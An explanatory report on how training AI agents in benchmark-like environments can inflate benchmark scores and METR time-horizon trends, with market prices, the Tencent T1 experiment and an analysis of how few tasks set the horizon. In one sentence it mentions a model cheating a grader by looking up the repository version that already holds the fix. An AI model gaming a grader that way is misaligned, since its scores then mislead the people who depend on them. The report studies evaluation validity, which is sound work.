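# How training on benchmark-like environments affects AI agent progress trends

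## Training environments, benchmarks and how a progress trend is drawn

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through websites, reading each result before taking the next step. Researchers track how quickly agents improve by giving successive models the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and plotting the results against the models' release dates. Forecasters then extend the trend to estimate when agents will manage work that takes a person a week or a month.

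The companies that make these models now do much of their practice-task training in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with an automatic grader. Many of these environments closely resemble the benchmarks, so training in them can raise a benchmark score more than it raises the ability to do other work. When that happens, the trend line rises faster than the underlying ability, and a forecast that extends the line gives dates that are too early. Nobody knows exactly how much of the recent rise comes from this effect, and plausible estimates shift the forecast dates by a year or more.

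### A repository with a failing test

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, distinguish the environment from the task. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the context that determines their effects, such as a file system or a mock travel website with listings and prices. The task consists of a prompt, which states the objective, and a grader, which determines whether the model met it. People in the industry use both terms loosely, and "environment" often means the two together.

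A training environment can be built from a bug that has already been fixed in a software project. The builder starts with the project's code repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them, and picks a bug that a user reported and a programmer fixed. The programmer also added a test, a short program that fails while the bug is there and passes once it is gone. The builder restores the repository to its state just before the fix, puts it in an isolated container on a server, and gives the model the user's report. The model can then run commands and edit files. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes environments that allow at most 200 turns for this. Once the model submits, the project's tests run, and the grader checks whether the right ones have gone from failing to passing. The training run in *What Broke & Why* (2026)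 used a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they did not.

Barber and Denain explain that common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task and favour whatever the successful ones did, so a task that the model always or never solves does not show which approach works better. Several of their interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model passes about 70% of the time may already need replacing. Environment builders therefore aim for a narrow range of difficulty, just beyond what current models can do reliably.

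The grader is easy to get wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each grader before and after the known correct change was applied. The grader had to return a fail before the change and a pass after it, and it also had to reject changes that broke working behavior. A stricter review then checked whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass, and the developers discarded tasks that failed these checks.

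### The same object as a benchmark

SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of tasks of this sort. Its designers took them from real bug reports and fixes in 12 popular Python projects. Under the grading rule described in *SERA* (2026), a model solves a task if the tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass now fails. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a SWE-bench task as having two components, a "task context" and a "gym environment", and "gym" is the field's usual word for a place to train. Developers use the score to update the model's weights in training and report it as a result in testing. Barber and Denain add a third use, in which developers collect successful attempts and train the model to copy them.

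This overlap is almost unavoidable. Benchmark designers want a quick, cheap and indisputable way to score answers, so that anyone can test any model, and RL needs the same kind of scoring many thousands of times. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment. Wei lists properties that make a task easy to train on, including agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, and the ability to check many solutions at once, and notes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar point in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He calls benchmarks "almost by construction verifiable environments" and describes teams at AI laboratories building environments that closely resemble them.

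Developers have automated much of the work of building look-alike tasks. The pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) started from 6 million proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share repositories, and kept 1 million for conversion into tasks whose structure "closely adheres to the SWE-bench standard". Where the original programmers had written no suitable test, an AI agent wrote one. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) names several other collections that present bug-fixing tasks explicitly as training environments. *SWE-smith* (2025) gave an early demonstration of the effect on scores. A model trained using its 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks human reviewers had checked. That model learned by copying successful attempts, without RL. Training on look-alike tasks can therefore support a good score,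 but this result does not separate gains in general programming skill from familiarity with the format.

A task family is a group of tasks that share format, tools and grading, such as repository bug fixes or security contests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, for instance for crossword puzzles of different sizes, and point out that a model's results within a family are correlated. That correlation is also a reason to expect practice on some tasks in a family to help with the rest.

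Environment-targeted training means training on new tasks that imitate a benchmark's task families, without training on the test tasks themselves. Scores can also be inflated in other ways. If test items leak into the training data, the model can reproduce the answers from memory, a problem that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) discusses as contamination. A model can also cheat the grader by passing without doing the work, for example by looking up the later version of the repository that already contains the fix. Finally, developers can tune the software around the model, improving its prompts, tools and control loop without changing the weights. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) contrasts this with training the model and leaving that software alone.

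Training environments can easily overlap with benchmarks. *What Broke & Why* trained a model directly on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, so any later score on those tasks would be a score on leaked items. *SWE-Universe* (2026) filtered out every code change that overlapped with known benchmarks before making environments from the rest. The filter prevents leaks, but the environments still resemble the benchmarks, so a model can get a lot of practice at the test's kind of problem without learning the test answers.

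METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, guards its tests in a similar way. It keeps most of its tasks private, chooses the software around the model using a separate small set of tasks, and has people review suspicious runs for cheating. None of these steps prevents a developer from training models on tasks of the same type. METR (2026) acknowledges this in a note on the limits of its method, saying that "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment". To avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, it says, an automatically gradable test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

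### Time horizons, doubling times and composite indices

Scores on a single benchmark are a poor way to chart long-run progress, because they rise from near zero to near the maximum within a few years and then flatten. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed charting the length of tasks that AI agents can complete instead. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. That length, measured in human working time, is the agent's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

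The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, who needs longer than someone who already knows the code.

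Doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. Each doubling takes up the same height on a logarithmic axis, so growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, for leading models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

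They trust the slope of this line more than the horizon of any one model. If the tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. This argument holds for errors that all models share. But developers may have given the newest models far more practice on look-alike tasks than the older ones, and the resulting error would then change the slope.

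A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks and is produced by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch AI uses a statistical method from educational testing that places students on one scale even when they took exams of different difficulty. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty using the models that were tested on several benchmarks. A model gets a higher index score by doing better on harder benchmarks.

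### General ability plus a boost

A simple sum captures what targeted training can do to a chart of time horizons:

measured log-horizon = general ability + boost

General ability and the boost are both measured in doublings. General ability is the horizon a model would have on tasks that no developer had targeted in training, and the boost is the increase specific to the benchmark's task families. Because the axis is logarithmic, a boost of one doubling turns a two-hour horizon into a four-hour one.

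If training on benchmark-like environments gives every model on the chart the same boost, each point sits too high by the same amount and the slope is still right. Forecast dates are then too early by a fixed interval. With a doubling time of seven months, for example, a constant boost of one doubling makes every predicted date seven months too early. A boost that grows from one model to the next distorts the trend more, because its growth adds to the slope. If developers later stop increasing the boost, perhaps because they have moved on to other kinds of work, the slope drops back to that of general ability. AI progress then appears to slow on the chart, although general ability has improved at the same pace throughout.

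In this example with invented numbers, general ability doubles every 7 months, or 1/7 of a doubling per month. The boost grows at the same rate, so the measured horizon grows by 2/7 of a doubling per month and doubles every 3.5 months. A forecaster who has only the chart would extend the line over two years and predict 24/3.5, or about 6.9, doublings, which is growth of about 116 times. If the boost stops growing today, the horizon doubles only 24/7, or about 3.4, times and grows about 11 times.

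Suppose also that today's measured horizon is 4 hours and that the boost has been growing for one year. The boost then accounts for 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.3, in that measurement.

| The boost over the next two years (illustrative) | Growth in the measured horizon | A 4-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| keeps growing at the same rate | about 116 times | about 464 hours |
| stops growing today | about 11 times | about 43 hours |
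| disappears, because testers switch to kinds of task nobody has trained for | about 3.3 times | about 13 hours |

In working time, 464 hours is nearly three months and 43 hours is about a week. Forecasters usually express the gap in dates, which makes it look smaller. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. The extended line reaches that length in about 19 months, while general ability with a frozen boost takes about 38 months.

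The invented rates are close to measured ones. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days for the whole period and 104 days when they used only models from 2024. A boost could have caused the difference, but a speed-up in general ability in 2024 would bend the line in the same way. They also caution that the faster stretch is hard to tell from noise.

Few estimates of the split exist. The example assigns half of the measured slope to the boost. *AI in 2025*, an editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, guesses with stated low confidence that only a quarter of apparent progress is real general improvement. It attributes another quarter each to hidden contamination, narrow fitting to benchmarks and narrow RL on particular tasks. If that guess held for a measured doubling time of 3.5 months, general ability would double only every 14 months. The guess rests on judgement,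 though, and the editorial also finds that progress in 2025 was as fast as ever on the measures its writer distrusts least.

Some statistical evidence supports dividing scores into a general part and a specific one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension on which all benchmarks rise together accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A much smaller second dimension, only borderline significant, distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on agent tasks and less well on advanced mathematics, in line with what Anthropic was thought to be working on. Epoch also reports a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between pairs in different categories, so benchmarks of the same kind share a little more than general ability.

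The same Epoch post gives a good reason to be careful with the word "general". Models might improve on everything at once because one underlying ability drives all the scores. But the scores would look roughly the same if developers were investing separately in each skill because customers demand all of them. In that case, much of the general ability inferred from the summed scores would be a collection of targeted gains. If developers built environments for enough kinds of work, the boost would no longer be a distortion, because the model would have practised most of what people want it to do. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, to be a major area of growth.

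One chart cannot separate general ability from a boost to scores, since many combinations of the two would produce the same line. Comparing two charts can help. If general ability moves both equally, the difference between their slopes shows how much faster one boost is growing than the other, which is why results on fresh tasks, unusual tasks and real work are so informative. But the comparison cannot reveal a boost that affects both charts equally. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, raises this worry about METR's time horizons and Epoch's index. Both sped up in 2024, which many people took as confirmation of each other. The essay argues that a common flaw in measurement could have produced both speedups, because people choose and design benchmarks to suit the models of the day.

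## The trade in environments that resemble benchmarks

The boost from training on benchmark-like tasks can keep growing only if developers keep finding new ones, and a market now supplies them. Specialist start-ups build environments, and companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell them too. AI developers also have their own teams building environments. Most contracts are confidential. Journalists and researchers have pieced together prices and some of the customers, but nobody has published what share of the environments imitates a benchmark, or how fast that share is growing.

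### Prices and volumes

The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed around the start of 2026 agreed that a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software engineering task costs $20,000. Simulated software costs extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a copy of a website at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Two founders independently said that exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

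The largest reported sum is Anthropic's. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Nobody has confirmed what it actually spent. If $1 billion went entirely to tasks, with nothing left for simulated software or exclusivity, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. The upper end looks implausible once computing is included. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. At that rate, 5 million tasks would need $12 billion of computing, while OpenAI's entire research and development computing is projected to cost $19 billion in 2026. Even so, several hundred thousand tasks would be far more than a benchmark, which may contain a hundred.

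One employee of an environment start-up estimated demand for RL at "perhaps 10-20x" the demand for benchmarks. This is only one person's estimate, but higher demand for RL makes sense. In Mechanize's recorded staff discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, the speakers explain that models learn little from each task in RL, so a developer needs many different tasks and accepts lower quality. A developer runs a good test suite repeatedly, so it will pay more for each test task.

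The interviews give less information on how closely the environments follow particular benchmarks. Interviewees used SWE-bench Verified as shorthand for a whole type of coding environment. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, offered bounties for new ones, including some based on prominent benchmarks. One interviewee thought the best environment builders were probably the people who had created widely used benchmarks. But a founder had seen coding environments move away from simple bug fixes and towards a simulated workplace with a project tracker and a code editor. If that shift is widespread, training now resembles the older benchmarks less than it did in 2025, and resembles programmers' work more.

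Sellers often cannot tell how customers use their environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say how much customers used his for RL and how much they used them to collect successful attempts for a model to copy. Sales figures alone would therefore not show how much practice any model received.

### Training sets named after benchmarks

Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, a catalogue of off-the-shelf data for developers to license, lists coding sets called Terminal Bench, SWE Atlas, SWEAP Pro and Tau 3. Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of command-line tasks, and Tau is the name of a benchmark series that tests agents on customer service. Another set, RLI, covers freelance work such as animation and game development. RLI stands for Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Scale AI helped to create. The catalogue lists "hillclimbing Scale's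 RLI" as one purpose of the set, which means making repeated changes to raise a score on that benchmark.

Scale AI says that it builds these sets to the same quality standards as its public benchmarks and keeps them separate from the test sets. If so, buyers get tasks that resemble the benchmark's but not the test answers. The company describes its Terminal Bench set as hard command-line tasks in isolated containers with automatic checks, which also describes the benchmark itself. These sets are a clear example of environment-targeted training, and they are sold openly. The catalogue gives no sales figures, however, and a company that sells such sets has an incentive to advertise the scores they can raise.

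Vendors also sell the same environments to competing developers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported in November 2026 that American companies were selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI laboratories. RL environments account for an unspecified part of that sum. The newsletter counted at least nine American sellers, including AfterQuery, which reportedly earned half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers. Forbes put China's share of Mercor's revenue at only 2% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this evidence comes from an anonymous source at a Chinese laboratory, and some from other outlets.

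Once a vendor has built an environment, selling it again costs almost nothing. Its value falls as models improve, so the vendor has a reason to sell it widely and soon. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI use, because they know those products work. American developers can buy exclusivity for four to five times the price, the same multiple that Epoch's interviewees gave, but the vendor can still apply what it learned from building the environment to the next customer's order.

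A boost from training on benchmark-like environments is harder to detect if leading developers and their followers train their models on the same tasks. Comparing those models with each other will not reveal the boost, since they all have it. It would show up only against older models, or on kinds of work that nobody sells environments for.

### What such training bought in one experiment

Developers seldom publish a model's scores from before and after training on a particular set of environments. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports both for environments built by its researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, to work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. Each gives the agent an instruction and an isolated container, and a hidden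 program checks the container's state once the agent stops.

The practice tasks came from a largely overlapping team. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, started with 639 tasks from a collection built on records of real terminal sessions. They used a language model to lengthen each task's reference solution, then to rewrite the checks and the instruction to match. They kept a task only if its solution passed its checks in a fresh container, and they built the next round from the tasks they kept. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each. The tasks also became much harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that the team used to measure difficulty across rounds, solved 90% of the first round's tasks within four attempts and 2.5% of the last round's.

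Yang and colleagues worked with three pools:

- TMax-15k has 14,601 tasks from a public collection, which they converted into Terminal-Bench's file layout.
- RST-38k contains all 37,484 synthetic tasks.
- T1-15k is a selection of 15,000 synthetic tasks. An AI model audited the candidates and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests or checks too weak to show that the work was done.

The base model solved 39 tasks (43.8%) in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training it to copy successful attempts at the synthetic tasks raised this to 44 (49.4%), and RL on T1-15k then raised it to 57 (64.0%). The reward during RL was the number of checks an attempt passed, divided by 20. Partly successful attempts therefore received some reward, which mattered because complete successes on the hard tasks were rare.

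The choice of pool seems to have mattered too. RL on TMax-15k, with a plain pass-or-fail reward and without the copying stage, reached only 47.2%. RL on the unfiltered RST-38k reached 59.9%. Yang and colleagues concede that the pass-or-fail run also differed from the final one in other ways, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of each change.

At the prices Barber and Denain report, 15,000 tasks would have cost between $3 million and $30 million. Generating the whole synthetic pool cost less than $2,000, excluding the far higher cost of compute during RL. The market price is therefore a poor guide to how many benchmark-like tasks a developer can obtain, at least in fields where a program can check the work.

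The gain from the two stages of training is roughly equivalent to eight months of progress on a time-horizon chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so tasks a quarter as long raised its odds of success fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. On that curve, doubling the odds corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Training raised the odds on Terminal-Bench from 39:50 to 57:32, a factor of 2.3, which corresponds to about 1.2 doublings, or eight months at a seven-month doubling time. This assumes that Terminal-Bench tasks behave like METR's. The trained model also started well behind the leaders, whose developers had probably already made much of this gain, and only the part that doesn't carry over to other work counts as a boost.

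#### The other two test suites

Yang and colleagues tested how far the gain carried over to two other sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench Hard has 100 tasks and, like the main benchmark, is scored by the share solved. Long-Horizon Terminal Bench has 46 long tasks and gives partial credit, so its scores show the average amount of work completed.

| Test suite | Base model | After copying | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
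| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (% solved) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (% solved) | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Long-Horizon Terminal Bench (average credit, %) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

The middle score for Terminal-Bench Hard, 28.3%, is doubtful. Li and colleagues reported that figure for a smaller model, and 30.0% for this model when trained by imitation. If the starting point is 30.0%, RL added 8 points instead of 9.7.

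All three scores rose, so the model's improvement was not limited to 89 particular tasks. Li and colleagues had also checked for copied text by comparing samples from four of the fifteen rounds with the tasks in the three benchmarks. They found no shared run of 13 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect "genuine capability transfer over benchmark overfitting".

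The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. In all three suites an agent types commands in a container and a program grades the result, and Yang and colleagues ran all three with the same agent software they had used in training. Members of the same team also created Long-Horizon Terminal Bench. Terminal-Bench Hard comes from the TMax collection, the source of one of the training pools. Yang and colleagues state that no test suite contributed tasks to any pool, but their copy of TMax has 14,601 tasks and Li and colleagues count 14,600 in the original, so there is no sign that anyone removed the 100 test tasks. Any overlap would have had a limited effect on the results, because the final run used TMax only to prepare the critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going and is discarded after training.

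A comparison with a general-purpose model gives a better hint of a family-specific boost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 12.5 points below the T1 model, but 37.3 on Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, 9.4 points above it. Ranking the two models by the first benchmark alone would therefore give the wrong order for longer tasks. This pattern is consistent with the T1 model's score on its main target overstating its ability on related work. However, this is only one pair of models, and the software used to run them may have affected the result. GPT-5.4 scored 54.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Tencent team's set-up and 77.3% in OpenAI's own coding tool, a larger difference than the total gain from T1 training. GPT-5.4's long-horizon score is the same in both rows of the paper's results, so it is unclear which software produced the comparison scores.

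The gain was also uneven within Terminal-Bench 2.1. RL raised the share of Medium tasks solved from 58% to 78%, but the share of Hard tasks only from 30% to 33%. Results by subject give mixed evidence on whether the boost was narrow. The model trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, in data science, scientific computing and mathematics. Data science made up only 3.7% of the training pool, so weakness there is consistent with a narrow boost. But debugging made up only 1.3% of the pool, and the model solved all five debugging tasks in the benchmark.

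We can't tell from the experiment how much of the 20-point rise came from better general ability and how much from a boost specific to terminal tasks, because nobody tested the model on anything else. Scores on spreadsheets, customer service or a programmer's real backlog, before and after the same training, would have separated the two.

### The dispute over motive

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, gave the best-known account of why developers build environments like these. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he was puzzled by models that do very well on hard tests but reintroduce a bug they have just fixed. One explanation he offered was that RL, unlike earlier stages of training, forces developers to choose what to train on. He had heard that every company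 has a team producing new environments. He thought people want good scores on release day, so they ask what training would help and "inadvertently" take inspiration from the tests.

Sutskever also compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100 hours, and expected the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student. Designing environments around tests would do little harm to forecasts if practice on test-like tasks generalised well, because the gains would show up elsewhere too. One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but transfer less well to other abilities.

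In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy described a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks" and called training on the test set "a new art form". His main argument is that benchmarks can double as environments, so teams "inevitably" build more environments like them. Neither he nor Sutskever was working at OpenAI at the time of these remarks, and Sutskever was repeating what he had heard.

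Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, disagreed in an online discussion of METR's time-horizon chart. He said outsiders exaggerate how much people at the laboratories care about benchmarks, though he did not claim they ignore benchmarks. He argued that these companies now have hundreds of millions of users, and that an ordinary user choosing between two products does not know or care about benchmark results. He added that OpenAI wants models that can handle long tasks, especially AI research tasks, for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark. A METR researcher, speaking personally, said that if the chart were driving investment, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, and their roadmaps would include target time horizons.

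Barak is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the answer. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, contends that laboratories do aim for higher scores on the time-horizon graph, and that this is a "non-negligible" driver of short-term progress. The essay presents this as a belief. Scale AI's catalogue is stronger evidence that a seller expects customers to pay for a higher score on a named benchmark, though those customers may not include the leading developers.

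### Why the distortion needs no intent

Even if Barak is right, the chart could still be distorted. Suppose a developer has never seen METR's chart and wants an agent that can work on software for hours. To train it with RL, the developer needs tasks that meet three conditions, which Karpathy set out in November 2025: the model can start a fresh attempt, it can make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process can reward each one. The developer will therefore choose tasks like METR's, which are long and self-contained, come from software and related fields, and have clear instructions and a program to check the result.

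Environments and benchmarks are often made from the same raw material as well. According to Ege Erdil, the chief technology officer of Mechanize, most software environments used to consist of very specific requirements that a program could check, and builders often scraped public repositories along with their tests. SWE-bench was built in much the same way, so a builder who had never heard of it could have ended up with nearly identical tasks.

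Scores also influence training because researchers use them to decide which training methods to keep. This adds a slow second layer of optimisation on top of RL. Erdil says that for every model a laboratory releases, it needs to test hundreds of checkpoints, or intermediate versions, that it never releases. If these internal tests resemble the public benchmarks, researchers will keep the methods that suit the benchmarks, even if no benchmark task enters the training data.

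The T1 experiment is an example of this layer. Yang and colleagues first tried a form of RL that compares several attempts at each task instead of using a critic. The reward showed no trend and the Terminal-Bench score was 51.7% at both checkpoints they tested, so they chose the version with a critic. During the final run, they tested the model on Terminal-Bench every ten steps and reported the highest score, although repeated tests of the same checkpoint could differ by about three tasks. They never trained on the benchmark, but they used it to help choose both the method and the checkpoint they reported.

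Intent would still affect how the distortion develops over time. If a developer were chasing published scores, it would shift its environment budget whenever attention moved to a new benchmark, so the boost would follow the charts that forecasters use. A developer building what its customers pay for would neglect some benchmarks, and outsiders could compare the popular charts with the slower progress on those. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected growth in office work and longer tasks, which fits a commercial motive but would also fit a developer chasing benchmark scores, since Scale AI and others now write benchmarks for office and freelance work.

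## METR's 2025 time-horizon chart and its few tasks of one to four hours

Barak and the METR researcher were arguing about a chart that METR published in March 2025 and extended with each major model release. Whatever developers intend, the effect of their training on the chart depends on which tasks METR chose and how it converts successes into hours.

### From 170 tasks to one line

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 automatically scored tasks. Sixty-six are small decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. The team wrote these to measure early models such as GPT-2, from 2019. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that people had eight hours each to work on. The other 97 cover almost the whole range of lengths in between, and nearly all come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's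 main task collection.

HCAST tasks take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator on graphics chips takes 8 hours. The full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reused the 11 families METR has published.

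METR then timed people on the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one unusually slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable timed attempts, METR relied on researchers' estimates. Because failed attempts are left out, and people often failed more than half the time on the longest tasks, Kwa and colleagues suspect that those tasks are harder than their stated lengths suggest.

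Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a graded score, METR set the cut-off at roughly what a skilled person achieves. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that bring the curve closest to the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon.

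The slope β sets how sharply success falls with task length. If the logarithms are to base 2 and β is 0.7, the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. A model with a two-hour horizon then has about a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task.

METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword puzzles of different sizes count as much as three unrelated tasks. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and fits a straight line to the successive leading models. In the current version of the paper, where OpenAI's o3 leads with a horizon of 110 minutes, the fitted horizon doubles every 207 days, close to the first version's 212. Kwa and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling the families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times.

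The fit uses every task, but tasks much shorter or longer than h carry little information about it. For example, almost any recent model can pick out the shell script, so that task does little to distinguish them. Whether a model's estimated horizon is one hour or four depends mainly on its record on tasks of about that length.

### Fourteen tasks

In *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, Shashwat Goel, who posts on LessWrong as shash42, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in this range. He thought people were reading far too much into so few tasks when they drew conclusions about investment, research priorities and when very capable AI will arrive.

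His example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the chart came out. Its horizon was 59 minutes, which implies that it should fail more than half of the tasks longer than an hour, but it succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, give or take 15 points. The estimate came out low because the model solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, and a curve with only two adjustable numbers could not fit both results.

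Only six tasks fell in that upper range. Most were capture-the-flag contests, security exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Goel suspected that Anthropic had been careful about training models in cybersecurity because of the danger of misuse. If his guess was right, the 59-minute figure partly reflected that caution.

The same sensitivity would let a developer raise its score. The HCAST paper describes every task in an appendix, sorted by length, and most of those between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours are security contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could write similar tasks or buy them from Scale AI, Mercor or Surge AI. Goel did not claim that the leading laboratories were doing this for the sake of the chart, and thought they probably had other reasons to train these skills. He noted that OpenAI had said openly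 that it was targeting them in Codex, its line of coding models. He worried that METR's tasks measure "exactly what the labs are focusing on", so the trend may not extend to other work.

### How far two tasks move the horizon

To get a sense of scale, suppose a suite has 70 equally weighted tasks and two invented models, A and B, each try every task once. The number of tasks at 80 and 160 minutes, and model A's results on them, follow Goel's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the other numbers are made up.

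| Task length | Tasks | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 40 minutes | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 80 minutes | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 160 minutes | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 320 minutes | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 640 minutes | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting METR's formula to model A's results gives a horizon of 57 minutes. The curve predicts 40% success on the 80-minute tasks, where A solved five of eight, and 22% on the 160-minute tasks, where it solved none. Goel found the same kind of bad fit.

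Suppose that model A, after some practice on security contests, passes one of the 160-minute tasks. Its horizon rises to 65 minutes, and a second success raises it to 74. Model B starts at 138 minutes. One more success on a 320-minute task raises its horizon to 167 minutes, and a success on a 640-minute task raises it to 219.

Two tasks out of 70 raised A's horizon by 29% and B's by 59%. At a doubling time of seven months, those gains equal about two and a half months of progress for A and nearly five for B.

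B gains more partly because the suite has fewer long tasks. The fitted curve acts roughly like a cut-off, with successes on the short side and failures on the long side, and each extra success moves the cut-off up by one task. If the suite has d tasks per doubling of length, one more success adds about 1/d of a doubling to the time horizon. METR's suite has 14 tasks between one and four hours, a span of two doublings, so d is 7 there. Another success in that range adds a seventh of a doubling, or about one month of progress at the trend rate.

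METR runs each task several times, so a model could pass some attempts and fail others, which would reduce these jumps. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that mixed results are less common than the curve implies. If attempts are independent, the curve predicts that a model's attempts at a given task will all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Practice that enables a model to do a task may therefore turn most of its failed attempts into successes at once.

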